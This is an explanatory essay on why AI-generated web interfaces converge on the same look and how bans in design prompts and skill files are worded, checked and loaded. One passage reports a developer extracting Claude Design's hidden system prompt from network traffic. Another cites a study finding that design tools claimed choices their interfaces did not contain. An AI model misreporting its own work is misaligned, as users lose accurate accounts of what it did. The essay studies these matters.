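# Prohibitions in AI design prompts and skill files, and whether they work

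## Why AI-generated interfaces look alike, and how users instruct the model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write the code for a web page from a request in ordinary language. Many people now make websites and app screens this way, some without reading the code. The results tend to look alike, and users who dislike this often tell the model to avoid purple gradients, rows of identical cards, or Inter, a free typeface common on the web. Whether such prohibitions can work depends partly on why the designs look alike and partly on how instructions affect a model's output.

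For *The web is losing its personality*, the design engineer Ahmad Shadeed asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for an online bank's landing page and kept the first result. Under the navigation bar is a small pill-shaped label with a lightning emoji and news of a feature. Below it are a two-line headline, "Banking Built for Modern Business", a sentence ending in "No hidden fees, ever", two buttons, and three large figures for money processed, customers and countries. Shadeed then kept the layout but himself changed the colours and replaced the text with copy for a coffee roaster. The label is now for an Ethiopian coffee, and the three figures are for cafés, hours and origins. With the text blurred, a visitor could not tell which business the page belongs to. Shadeed's complaint is that the layout fit the new text without any adjustment.

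Shadeed lists other signs that someone accepted the first attempt at a page: headlines filled with a colour gradient, soft coloured blobs in the background, text that starts blurred and then sharpens, and sales copy built on "no this, no that". He considers them all valid choices and objects only to their overuse.

### How a model writes a page

A web page is written as text, which a browser renders as an image. HTML defines the page's structure, CSS sets its fonts, colours and spacing, and JavaScript controls its behaviour. A language model writes this text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Writing a page takes thousands of these steps.

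Suppose that after a model writes `font-family:`, the probability that it writes Inter next is 60%, and the probability of a less common serif is 2% (invented figures, for illustration). If fifty users each request a page, about thirty pages will use Inter and one will use the serif, so the collection is monotonous even though each typeface is drawn at random. Earlier choices also affect later ones. Once the code contains a purple gradient, whatever usually accompanies purple gradients becomes more probable.

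A short request leaves most of these choices open. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces where they get made when people create software by describing it, a practice called "vibe coding". The researchers reviewed 63 papers, posts and forum threads on the practice and worked through six popular tools. A user types something like "a playful website appealing to children", and the model chooses the layout, palette, wording and components in one go, before the user has seen anything. Of the six tools, only Replit's requested more detail when the prompt was too short. In one of the paper's examples, models produced a minimalist layout for a Japanese site and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design favours dense pages.

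Users and developers can put instructions in three main places. The user message is the request itself. The system prompt holds standing instructions that the model receives before any request; the company behind a tool usually writes it, and the user may never see it. A skill file is a document of instructions that an agent (a model that can open files and run programs) loads when a task matches the file's description. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025) explains why skill files are useful for design guidance. In a system prompt, the guidance accompanies every request, including requests to debug Python or write an email, and giving a model too much text can make its work worse. A skill file adds the guidance only for relevant tasks, such as building a web page.

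All three reach the model as text that precedes the page it writes, and they shift the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The shift can be large. In *Generative UI* (2026), researchers replaced a short "Style" section in their system instructions with longer versions that specified colours and fonts, and the resulting pages matched them, including the generated images and icons. Those were positive specifications, but a prohibition such as "never use Inter" also enters the model as text and removes nothing from its vocabulary.

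### Where the default look comes from

In a November 2025 post, Anthropic described the default look of AI-generated interfaces at the time as the Inter font, purple gradients on white backgrounds and minimal animation. It attributed this look to "distributional convergence", explaining that designs that suit any site and offend nobody dominate the web and therefore the training data. Without other direction, the model samples from this "high-probability center". The post supports the explanation with screenshots of pages made with and without a design skill, but contains no measurements of the training data or the pages.

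There is independent evidence that websites were becoming more alike well before language models wrote any of them. *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design*, a 2021 study by Goree, Crandall and colleagues, used 227,802 images of 10,482 websites from 2003 to 2019 to compare the sites by colour, layout and visual features that a neural network had learned. The sites belonged to large companies, ranked among the most visited, or had been nominated for a web award. The average distance between page layouts had fallen by more than 30% since 2007, and it fell by 43% between 2010 and 2019. *Average Distance Decreases*, a web page that appears to present the same project, describes how coloured backgrounds gave way to mostly off-white ones, and dense columns to blank space.

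Goree and colleagues found that the use of a few specific code libraries strongly predicted which layouts resembled each other, and also pointed to standardised colour schemes and the need to fit mobile phones. The designer hipuku (2026), in *The Default Is Not a Design Decision*, adds platform rules, from Apple's interface guidelines of 1987 to Google's Material Design of 2014, and the ready-made component collections that spread with the design tool Figma. Some of this uniformity helps people, because a button that looks like other buttons needs no explanation. hipuku objects that designers used research supporting this functional consistency to defend identical typefaces and moods. On this view, AI accelerates an old trend. Smashing Magazine's *The Grayscale Problem* (2025) also argues this, saying that models blend content that was "already trending towards a perfect average".

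The material a company supplies with a model can also produce sameness, as well as the training data. In 2024 Figma withdrew an AI feature, Make Designs, after the designer Andy Allen showed that it repeatedly returned near-duplicates of Apple's Weather app. According to hipuku, Figma's Noah Levin traced the fault to two design systems that the company had commissioned for the feature.

Researchers who study text more often blame post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers to instructions, then reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Several studies found less variety in models' answers after post-training than before it. To find where the loss begins, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, took four open models at successive stages of post-training, collected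 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the answers to most requests already scored above 0.7 after fine-tuning. The later, reward-based stages raised the scores only modestly.

That left open whether the example answers had caused the sameness or only exposed it. The researchers then trained a raw model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a small set of instructions that included metaphors in the form "X is a Y", and asked it for metaphors about five topics, including time, doubt and hope. None of the training metaphors dealt with those topics, yet the model favoured one image for four of the five. When the researchers added one example of the image the model already favoured most, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When they instead added one odd example, "time is a sandwich",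 the model still wrote that time is a river. The odd metaphor took hold only after five to seven repetitions.

Raw models with no post-training also showed favourites under the right prompt. When asked to complete a sentence about time, Llama 3.1 produced varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. When the sentence was preceded by "Sure! Happy to help.", it used a river 87% of the time. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the favourites form in pretraining and may follow from its objective, which rewards a model for giving the highest probability to the text that came next. Post-training then brings favourites out, but it sometimes replaces the image that dominates in the raw model with another. The researchers suspect that a raw model has several favourites, and that different prompts or training examples expose different ones.

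This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the convergence originates in pretraining. But a preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues found that the frequency of an image in the training text could not by itself predict which image a model would converge on, so Anthropic's explanation that models favour what is common on the web is probably too simple. All of this evidence comes from text, and typefaces may not behave like metaphors. The fine-tuning experiments also used a single small model. Encouragingly for people who write prompts, the surrounding text can shift even a model's strong preferences. When the researchers put nature-themed examples before the request, the raw model's images moved towards mist, seeds and fog.

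### From purple gradients to cream and rust

By the spring of 2026 designers were recognising a different look. CodePen's *chris corner check it b4 u wreck it* (2026), published in May, begins with the website of an airport café in Bend, Oregon, whose design the writer immediately attributed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The website of a second restaurant in the town had the same look. The post lists its signs as one italic word in the headline, tiny capitals above it, one solid button beside one outlined button, and cards that all react when the pointer passes over them. The writer thought the style was more widespread than Bootstrap, a popular library of page components, had ever been. The writer also thought it much nicer than what came before, though the sites had basic faults such as grey text too pale to read.

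Kyle Chayka described the new style in The New Yorker that June. In a passage quoted in Nick Heer's *The Claude Aesthetic*, on the blog Pixel Envy, Chayka lists beige and cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents, large serif typefaces with italics for emphasis, widely spaced subheadings and ticker-like bars of text, and connects them with Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool. (Serifs are the small strokes at the ends of letters in most book type; Inter has none.) Heer responded "Well, darn" to the off-white and the orange, apparently because his own site used both. He also observed that people were now removing any trace of AI style from their work, whether a machine or a person had put it there. The designer Naz Hamid, whom Heer also quotes, based a new palette on blueprints, indigo dye and denim. Another designer, Ethan Marcotte, cited Chayka's article when he redesigned his site, according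 to Nick Simson's *The vibes are off*.

Serifs had spread beyond generated pages by then. In WIRED's *AI Has Come for Serif Fonts*, a source named Vadgama observed that Claude was defaulting to serifs, while AI companies such as Runway, Perplexity and Manus had adopted similar typefaces for their brands. Vadgama's explanation is that serifs descend from calligraphy and suggest a human hand. In *The AI Aesthetic*, Jim Nielsen noticed other design habits spreading from AI products to ordinary software, such as shimmering text to show that a program is busy. So a cream page with a serif headline may have been generated by a model or designed by a person influenced by AI companies' websites.

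None of the writers counted anything, but their impressions agree closely enough to make a change in the default seem believable. The existing stock of web pages cannot have gone from purple to rust in a few months, so the cause is more likely the model's later training or the prompts around it. CodePen's writer suspected the prompts, because the look seemed to arrive when Anthropic began promoting skills and published one for design. That is a guess from timing, but if it is right, the instructions against the old default helped to produce the new one.

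### Measuring the sameness

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) sets out two kinds of convergence that text researchers distinguish, and both also occur in interfaces. One model may repeat itself across answers, and models that different companies trained separately may give the same answer.

Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Design Theater*, gave 24 design tasks to five tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt) and compared the 120 interfaces. The average distance between two tools varied little from pair to pair, both in overall appearance (0.119 to 0.151) and in layout (0.181 to 0.211). Colour varied more, with the most different pair almost twice as far apart as the closest pair. The narrow ranges for appearance and layout mean that every pair of tools differed by about the same amount. The researchers interpret this as convergence, but without human designs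 for the same tasks, nobody can tell whether that amount is small. About a quarter of the design decisions that the tools described in their explanations did not fully appear in the interface, so a tool's claim to have followed a prohibition is poor evidence that it did.

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison with human designers. Its 160 briefs place each of 80 interface tasks, such as a dashboard, a settings page or a form, in two different businesses. One brief asks for a mortgage application screen for a brand named Hearthline and gives the borrower's name, address, income and purchase price. No brief mentions visual style or how to organise the page. Fifteen models from ten companies each designed a standalone web page for every brief, producing 2,400 designs, and human designers worked from the same briefs.

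The benchmark rests on a similarity score for two pages, S, which runs from 0 to 1. Software first cuts each rendered page into segments: a navigation bar, a table, a panel. Two image-recognition models convert a picture of every segment into a list of numbers, and a further layer adjusts those numbers. The researchers trained that layer on pairs of pictures to disregard changes of wording, icons, spacing and colour theme, and to react when somebody deletes, reorders or rearranges elements. An algorithm then matches the segments of one page with those of the other and may leave a segment unmatched if nothing resembles it. Each matched pair adds its similarity, multiplied by the smaller of the two segments' weights; large segments and those visible without scrolling weigh more. Dividing the sum by the larger page's total weight gives a structure score. A separate comparison of the two palettes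 gives a colour score, and the final figure is

S = 0.9 × structure + 0.1 × colour.

The distinctiveness of a pair is 1 − S. To check the score, three reviewers compared two pairs of designs in each of 100 cases and picked the pair whose designs were more alike. In the 80 cases that produced a pooled choice, the score matched it 82.5% of the time. The reviewers agreed with each other 85% of the time.

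Two measures are based on this score. Originality is the average distinctiveness of designs that models from different companies made for the same brief. Creative range is the average distinctiveness of one model's two designs for the same task in two different businesses. A third measure, appropriateness, is the share of checklist items that a design satisfies, such as showing the purchase price as exactly $420,000.

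| Measure | Average of 15 models | Lowest model | Highest model | Human designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.592 | 0.547 (Kimi K3) | 0.646 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.764 |
| Creative range | 0.581 | 0.472 (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.634 (GLM-5.3) | 0.902 |
| Appropriateness | 97.2% | 93.4% (MiniMax M3) | 99.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 98.0% |

The models meet the brief's requirements about as well as people do, but their designs are much more alike than people's. Similarity between different companies' models and similarity among one model's own designs need separate measures, as GPT-6 Astra shows. Of the fifteen models, its designs differed most from those of other companies' models and least from one another, because it applied its own style to nearly everything. Across all fifteen, the two rankings had no detectable relation.

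A page that fails the brief can easily look different from the others, so originality alone is not a sign of good design. In a supplementary test of eighteen more models, Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810 for originality, above the human figure, but met only 73.7% of the criteria.

Rusia and colleagues let the designers adapt references from public galleries, so the human designs did not start from a blank page. The originality figure of 0.764 compares human designs only with model designs, not with each other. The benchmark also does not measure how much a single designer repeats their own work. The 0.902 for creative range may partly reflect the fact that different people drew the two pages, whereas each model was compared only with itself. The gap in creative range is therefore less certain than the gap in originality. All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI products for interface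 design and owns one of the galleries the designers could use.

The benchmark's score mostly measures structure. Colour accounts for a tenth of it, and training pushed it to disregard changes of theme and lettering. A model that obeyed "no Inter, no purple" but kept its usual layout would therefore score almost the same. The sameness that Rusia and colleagues measured lies largely in structure, which the best-known bans do not mention. They also gave every model the same plain prompt at default settings, without asking for variety or listing things to avoid, so the 0.592 and 0.581 describe what models do without such instructions.

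## How design prompts and skill files word their prohibitions

Anthropic and OpenAI publish interface design instructions that anyone can paste into a system prompt or install as a skill file, and independent developers have written others. These documents are good evidence of what people forbid, but not of whether the prohibitions work, because they contain advice and screenshots rather than measurements.

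The wording of a prohibition affects what a model needs to obey it and whether a program can check the result. A named ban identifies an exact item ("never use Inter"), and a category ban covers a class of items ("avoid generic fonts"). Either may come with an alternative. Some bans forbid the model to repeat itself from one page to the next, and conditional bans allow an item where it suits the content.

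### Anthropic's prompts of autumn 2025

Anthropic's November 2025 post contains a short prompt about typography alone. It first bans a category, "boring, generic fonts", and then specifically bans Inter, Roboto, Open Sans, Lato and default system fonts. It goes on to recommend nine typefaces, grouped by purpose, such as Playfair Display for an editorial look and JetBrains Mono for a look that suggests code. The rest is advice on contrast, such as making a headline at least three times the size of the text instead of one and a half times, and an instruction to load the chosen font from Google Fonts, a free library.

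A ban on a named item, such as the font Inter, is the easiest kind to obey because the model only has to write a different name. A program can search the code for the banned name, but a crude search can flag harmless text and miss real violations. A search for "Inter" also matches "interactive" and Inter Tight, a separate typeface. It matches `font-family: Satoshi, Inter, sans-serif` too, although visitors see Inter there only if Satoshi fails to load. If system fonts are banned, a search can miss them because Tailwind, a popular styling library, uses them by default, without the page's code naming them. A more reliable program would open the page in a browser and inspect the fonts on screen.

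To follow a category ban on generic typefaces, the model has to estimate which typefaces are generic, based on the same training that gave it the habit of choosing them. Because a program can't search for "generic", checking the output requires either a list of typefaces or a human or machine judge. A list turns the category into a set of named bans, and different judges may disagree about which typefaces are generic.

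The prompt lists nine alternatives to Inter, so the model does not have to come up with a replacement. A program can also check that a page does not use Inter and does use one of the nine. But Anthropic presents the nine as examples, so a page that uses neither Inter nor any of the nine may also comply.

Lists of alternatives also need maintenance. Three weeks earlier, *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025) had included a version that recommended fourteen typefaces. Five of them were gone by November. Four of those (Clash Display, Satoshi, Cabinet Grotesk and Obviously) are not in Google Fonts, so Anthropic may simply have corrected a mistake. The fifth, Fraunces, is in Google Fonts, and within six months it was reportedly on one of Anthropic's own lists of overused fonts.

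The November post also has a prompt of roughly 400 tokens for whole pages. It opens with a description of the model's own tendency towards generic output, because Anthropic found that such context helps. Most of the text is positive advice on typography, colour, motion and backgrounds. After that comes a list of four things to avoid:

- overused fonts, with Inter, Roboto, Arial and system fonts as examples
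- clichéd colour schemes, particularly purple gradients on white
- predictable layouts and component patterns
- "cookie-cutter design" that lacks a character of its own

The list becomes vaguer as it goes on. It gives four examples for fonts, one for colour and none for layout, although Rusia and colleagues found most of the sameness in layout.

Putting examples in brackets also makes it unclear what else the ban covers. Lato is on the typography prompt's list but not on this one. A person would probably guess that it counts as overused, but a model that reads the ban literally might not. Anthropic warns developers that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, does not "silently generalize an instruction from one item to another". The warning is not about design, but it suggests that the bracketed names may affect the output more than the category they illustrate.

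The prompt ends with a ban on repetition. Anthropic had noticed that Claude, steered away from the usual fonts, often settled on Space Grotesk, and so the prompt warns against common choices "across generations", meaning separate runs of the model. To obey fully, the model would need to know what it had produced in other runs, and a new conversation does not contain that information. In practice it can treat Space Grotesk as one more named ban and otherwise try to be unusual. A program cannot check this on a single page either. It would need a batch of pages and a count of how often each font recurs. (The typography prompt in the same post recommends Space Grotesk.)

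Rajasekaran lists "call out common defaults" as one of three strategies that gave consistently better results. The November post shows a landing page, a blog and an admin dashboard, each made with and without the general prompt. Because the prompt contains both bans and recommendations, these pairs cannot show which of them improved the pages.

### The original skill file

The same post mentions a "new" design plugin for Claude Code, which dates the original skill file to about November 2025. Anthropic's *frontend-design* repeats much of the general prompt in stronger language. One sentence beginning "NEVER use generic AI-generated aesthetics" replaces the four-item list. The warning about repetition is now "NEVER converge on common choices (Space Grotesk, for example) across generations", and it comes shortly after a statement that no design should be the same.

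The capitals give the model no new information. It still has to work out which choices are predictable without seeing its other pages. The capitals may make the model give the instruction more weight, which doesn't always help. In a passage about tools, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to replace phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST" with ordinary wording, because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may respond to them too readily. This may not be true of instructions about fonts.

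The skill file bans Arial and Inter but, unlike the typography prompt, names no typefaces to use instead. The model should "opt instead for distinctive choices", which is another category. For the overall style, it should "pick an extreme" from eleven suggestions, including brutally minimal, retro-futuristic, editorial and art deco, or find another. For layout, which the NEVER line covers only in general terms, the file includes positive suggestions such as asymmetry, overlap and diagonal flow.

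Neither NEVER line has an exception. If a company's brand typeface is Inter and an employee asks for a page in the company style, the request contradicts the skill, and the file has no rule for settling the conflict.

### From "never" to "only if"

Anthropic rewrote its *frontend-design* skill file in about June 2026. A registry entry added on 5 June still has the original description, and the new text was online by the middle of the month. The date is approximate because directories can lag behind the files they list. In November, for example, the skills.sh page for the skill showed a later text under a summary of the original, which still mentioned avoiding overused fonts.

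The rewritten file, Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, has no capitalised NEVER and doesn't mention Inter or purple. Anthropic tells the model to work as the design lead of a small studio whose client has already rejected templated proposals, and to take its ideas from the materials, instruments and vocabulary of the page's subject. Anthropic then describes three looks that AI-generated designs cluster around. The first has a cream background (#F4F1EA), a high-contrast serif headline and a terracotta accent. The second is nearly black with a single accent in acid green or vermilion. The third imitates a newspaper, with thin rules, square corners and dense columns.

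Anthropic calls these looks legitimate for some briefs and asks the model to avoid them only where the brief leaves the choice open. If the user requests one, "the brief's own words always win". This resolves conflicts like the one that the company with Inter as its brand typeface would have had with the original.

Anthropic also sets conditions on two parts of a web page. The hero, the large area at the top, often holds a big number, a small label and a few supporting statistics. Anthropic calls this arrangement "the template answer" and tells the model to use it only "if that's truly the best option". It also tells the model to use numbered markers (01, 02, 03) only if the content is a sequence.

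A program can find a row of statistics or a "01" in the code, but it cannot determine whether the condition that permits it is met. The condition about sequences is at least a question of fact, since the steps of a recipe have an order that the benefits of a bank account lack. "Truly the best option" is much looser. Applying it requires a model to generate other openings and compare them, and a model biased toward its default can always rate the default best. A conditional ban therefore avoids bad results when the default is right, but makes violations hard to identify.

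The rewrite also gives the model a way to recognise generic choices. Before writing code, the model drafts a plan with four to six colours, the typefaces, a layout and one memorable element. It then works through a similar prompt to see whether it would arrive at a similar plan, and revises any part that would recur. This test doesn't require an up-to-date list of bad fonts, but the model has to predict its own habits accurately. The rewrite replaces the ban on repetition with a suggestion that the model record what it has tried, if it has somewhere to keep notes. Such notes give the model at least part of the information it needed to follow the original ban.

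Anthropic revised the file again within about three months. According to Claude Marketplaces' *frontend design*, a copy of the plugin last updated on 21 August listed new signs of AI design, and the full text of the revised file was online by 10 September. Anthropic added two clusters to the three looks. The first is identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows. The second is a set of small habits that appear on pages about any subject: spaced-out capitals above every heading, items separated by middle dots, near-black in place of black, and an arrow after the text of every button.

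| Item | Original, about November 2025 | About June 2026 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter, Roboto, Arial | Named ban | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Purple gradients on white | Named ban | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but decorative gradients count as a default |
| Layout | Category ban on predictable layouts | Newspaper layout listed as a default | Identical rounded cards added |
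| Repetition across pages | Ban in capitals | Suggestion to keep notes | Suggestion to keep notes |
| Large statistic in the hero | Not mentioned | Conditional ban | Conditional ban |
| Numbered markers | Not mentioned | Conditional ban | Conditional ban |
| One accented word in a headline, labels in capitals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Plain "avoid" |
| Surprising hover effects | Recommended | Optional | Generic if on every card |

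Anthropic still uses plain prohibitions. The latest version adds a list of three typographic treatments to avoid: accenting a single word or phrase in a headline, setting labels in capitals, and adding unnecessary labels above content. These are more concrete than "predictable layouts". A program could find labels in capitals quite easily, but deciding whether a label is unnecessary still takes judgement.

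Some of the newer bans also cover things Anthropic once encouraged. The original asked for "hover states that surprise", but Anthropic now treats hover transitions on every card as a sign of AI. The June version suggested an extra typeface for captions or data, and by September the list of defaults included a monospaced typeface for small data labels. CodePen's writer suspected that the company's own instructions helped create the later look. The reversals fit that explanation but don't prove it, since Anthropic may have been reacting to habits that arose in training.

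### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic doesn't explain the changes in either rewritten file. The closest thing to an explanation is in its *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, which describes the same cream, serif and terracotta look as that model's default. The guide warns that instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to move the model to another fixed palette instead of producing variety. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026) had summarised this advice by 16 April, before the June rewrite.

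"Don't use cream" is a named ban with no alternative. Anthropic's guide groups it with "make it clean and minimal", a vague positive request that also fails to identify a palette. The guide instead recommends giving a concrete specification or having the model propose four directions for the user to choose from. Its sample specification includes five exact colour values and a corner radius of four pixels. In November 2025, Anthropic had advised against this much detail, giving exact colour codes as an example of instructions that were too low-level. It also reported then that telling Claude to "avoid Inter and Roboto" improved results immediately. That report is compatible with the guide's criticism of "don't use cream" if a ban removes one default and lets in another, but Anthropic published no figures for either claim.

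The same guide says that Opus 4.8 needs less design prompting than earlier models. That may explain why the general prompt shrank to a short snippet, but it cannot explain why the skill file roughly doubled in length. The snippet is almost the same as the old NEVER line, except that its ban on purple gradients now covers those on dark backgrounds too. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* contains the same snippet, near the same warning that generic instructions merely shift the palette. *Prompting best practices* still reproduces the whole 2025 prompt, including the passage on Space Grotesk. Developers who copy from the documentation therefore get the old bans instead of the conditional advice in the current skill.

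*Prompting best practices* also recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. Where a ban is necessary, it advises giving the reason. For example, Anthropic improves a bare "NEVER use ellipses" by explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. A model can then infer that other unpronounceable symbols are also a problem. The latest skill file also gives a reason for avoiding one shade of terracotta, #D97757. It is Anthropic's own accent colour for Claude, so using it on somebody else's website reveals where the design came from.

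### The list in Claude Design

Anthropic released its design tool, Claude Design, on 17 April 2026. The developer Linas Valiukas recorded the network traffic while the tool built a site for him and found the system prompt in it, 30,240 characters long. Valiukas, in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, quotes its list of "AI slop" tropes:

- aggressive use of gradient backgrounds
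- containers with rounded corners and a coloured accent on the left border
- imagery drawn in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code
- overused fonts: Inter, Roboto, Arial, Fraunces and system fonts

The list comes from a single session. An anonymous repost of Anthropic's *Claude Design System Prompt* (2026) matches several of his other quotations, which makes the list more credible.

These bans are narrower than those in the original skill. A program could detect a rounded box with a coloured left border from two or three CSS properties, but somebody would have to choose a threshold for "aggressive" gradients. Elsewhere, the prompt has a more precise version of the SVG ban, under which Claude may not draw anything in SVG more complicated than a square, circle or diamond and should use a placeholder instead. Valiukas attributes this to the model's poor drawing. If that is right, Anthropic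 could drop the ban once the model draws better. Another rule forbids `scrollIntoView`, a browser command that moves the page to a chosen element, because it can break the surrounding application. The repost also shows an alternative, which is to use other scrolling methods.

One rule allows Claude to use emoji only if the design system does. When a company's design system is available as a file, a program could check it for emoji without any judgement of taste.

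Valiukas describes a fallback for cases where nothing else determines the style: Helvetica, whites with a saturation below 0.02 and at most two accent colours. This is precise enough to check, but it can conflict with the ban on Arial. Windows does not normally include Helvetica and substitutes Arial, so a page that follows the instruction can show many visitors a banned font.

For a surf-retreat business, the tool chose Instrument Serif, Figtree and JetBrains Mono, with a palette of bone, ink and terracotta. None of the fonts was on the banned list, but the page still resembled the look that Anthropic described two months later as a default.

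### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Frontend with GPT-5* included Inter among its recommended fonts, but by March 2026 the company was telling developers to avoid it. *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4* (Fioca, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) offers a set of "hard rules" as a starting prompt. The rules advise against Inter, Roboto, Arial and system fonts, which Anthropic's skill lists in the same order. Like Anthropic, OpenAI attributes the default look to frequent patterns in the training data.

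The layout rules are much more specific than Anthropic's. By default a page has no cards, and the hero never has any. Elsewhere a card is allowed only if it contains something the user interacts with. The model imagines removing the border, shadow, background and rounded corners; if nothing becomes harder to use or understand, the element should not be a card. The model also considers whether the first screen could belong to a different brand without its navigation bar, a test similar to Shadeed's demonstration with the bank and the coffee roaster. A program could check whether a card contains a link or a button, but both thought experiments need a judge.

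Fioca and colleagues also ask for "no purple bias or dark mode bias". Taken literally, this bans repeated use of purple or dark mode, since a single purple page isn't evidence of a bias. Other limits are purely numerical: at most two typefaces, one accent colour, and no more than six sections. They make a general exception for existing websites and design systems, whose established patterns the model should preserve.

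OpenAI published a longer set of rules for its next model, GPT-5.5. The *Frontend prompt instructions* forbid cards inside other cards, decorative orbs and blurred blobs of light. Letter spacing must be zero, and cards may have a corner radius of at most eight pixels unless an existing design system requires more. A program can check both numbers. Besides purple, the instructions limit palettes dominated by cream and beige, dark blue and slate, or brown and orange. The model must check its own work by scanning the colours in its CSS before finishing, and revise the page if one of these themes dominates.

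In March OpenAI recommended gradients, images or patterns in place of flat backgrounds, but its GPT-5.5 instructions forbid a hero with a gradient background. Anthropic had made a similar reversal with the typeface Fraunces, which it first suggested as an alternative and later banned.

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, is shorter. It advises developers who need a particular look to specify the images and typography, including the typeface if it matters, and to supply a reference picture for details that are hard to describe. It lists no banned fonts or colours, and most of its remaining prohibitions are conditional: the model should remove decorative numbering, filler badges and headings that repeat what the interface already makes clear, but keep necessary labels.

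### Skills that audit a finished page

Some community skills still follow the pattern of the original Anthropic file. OpenClaw's *Anthropic Frontend Design* sorts its rules under AVOID and MANDATE, and bans emoji used as icons along with the familiar fonts and gradients. The mandates are also categories, such as "unique typography", so a model that obeys the named bans still has to decide what counts as unique.

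Other skills apply their bans after the page exists. *DeSlop*, by the.jacked.dev, provides a skill that checks an existing app against three catalogues. The visual catalogue includes gradient text and emoji used as icons, the wording catalogue includes "Supercharge" and invented testimonials, and the structural catalogue includes cards within cards and dashboards made of four statistic tiles. Claude reports the file and line of each finding, so a developer can look at the code and disagree. An audit also changes the model's task from avoiding a pattern while writing to recognising it in existing code.

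the.jacked.dev's central rule is that "removal is not the product". Replacing a purple gradient with a teal one only creates new slop, by this account, so after the audit Claude writes a half-page design brief with three words for the product's character and one bold choice. The user approves it before anything changes. Claude then restyles the app and repeats the audit. The final test is to squint at the result: if it could be any app in its category, Claude goes back to the brief. An existing logo colour or typeface stays, even if it happens to be on a list.

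A browser extension can find some of these patterns without a language model to judge what is generic. ccm-design-engineer's *10 Tools to Fix Claude Code's Frontend Slop* describes Impeccable, a skill with eighteen commands and a Chrome extension that highlights accent borders and sparklines (miniature line charts) on the page. Both are recognisable from the code or the screen, but a person or a model still has to decide whether a particular sparkline is informative.

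## Whether a prohibition reaches the model and stays in force

A prohibition can change a page only if its text is in the model's context, meaning everything the model has received when it writes. A system prompt is always there, but a skill file is there only after the agent opens it. In a long session, the software may later remove part of the skill file. A ban that stays in context still competes with other instructions and with existing code. The studies below measured these steps in coding tasks and plain text, and none tested a ban on a font or a colour.

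### From the file to the context

According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, a session starts with only the name and a short description of each installed skill. The model reads the rest of a skill's file, including the bans, only if it judges from the description that the skill is relevant to a request. A user can bypass this decision by typing a slash and the skill's name.

If the model does not open the skill, it writes the page without reading the bans. A user who sees Inter and a purple gradient may conclude that the model ignored the instruction. Stronger wording would not help, because the model would not read it either. Anthropic therefore recommends checking separately whether Claude opens the skill for the right requests and whether the output is then as intended. The test is to run the same requests in fresh sessions with the skill on and off.

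The model may never see the descriptions of some installed skills. Claude Code limits the length of the description list, by default to 1% of the context window (the most text the model can take in at once). When the list is too long, Claude Code drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least, and leaves only their names. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See* (2026), a developer with 84 installed skills found that five had reached the model as bare names, with no error message. A newly installed design skill could easily be among the first to lose its description, since nobody has used it yet.

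### How often agents open the skills they need

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from January 2026, reports an early measurement of how often a coding agent opens a skill. Vercel packaged documentation for new features of its web framework, Next.js, as a skill. In 56% of cases the agent never opened it, and the pass rate was 53%, the same as with no documentation. Vercel then added a line to AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that many coding agents receive at the start of a session. The line told the agent to explore the project and then invoke the skill. With this line, the agent invoked the skill in more than 95% of cases, and the pass rate rose to 79%.

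Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, found similar rates on a wider range of work. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 tasks, each with skills that people had written for that task. Claude opened at least one skill in 62% of runs and all the relevant skills in 49%. When the researchers added unrelated skills, Claude opened all the relevant ones in 31% of runs.

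Models open far fewer of the skills they need when a very large number are installed. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) kept the tasks and their relevant skills fixed and added irrelevant ones. With none added, three open-weight models opened 73.6% of the skills they needed, and opened no skills in 9.3% of runs. With 1,000 added, they opened 27.4% of the needed skills, and opened no skills in 51.6% of runs.

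The models could still recognise the right files. When the researchers asked them only to choose skills, without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the needed ones from the same long list. On ten of the tasks, blanking out the irrelevant descriptions raised the share of needed skills that the models opened from 18.3% to 63.3%. The researchers conclude that each description acts as a small extra instruction ("load this if …") that competes with the task.

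In one case, MiniMax M2.5 had to turn data into an interactive chart with D3, a graphics library. Its prompt included an instruction to consider the available skills before starting. The model planned a bubble chart and a data table but never opened the D3 skill, and it failed the task.

Few projects have 1,000 skills. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of four among fairly popular code repositories that have more than one skill. With ten irrelevant skills present, the models that Liu, Chen and Zhang tested opened no skills in 13% of runs, not much more often than with no irrelevant skills.

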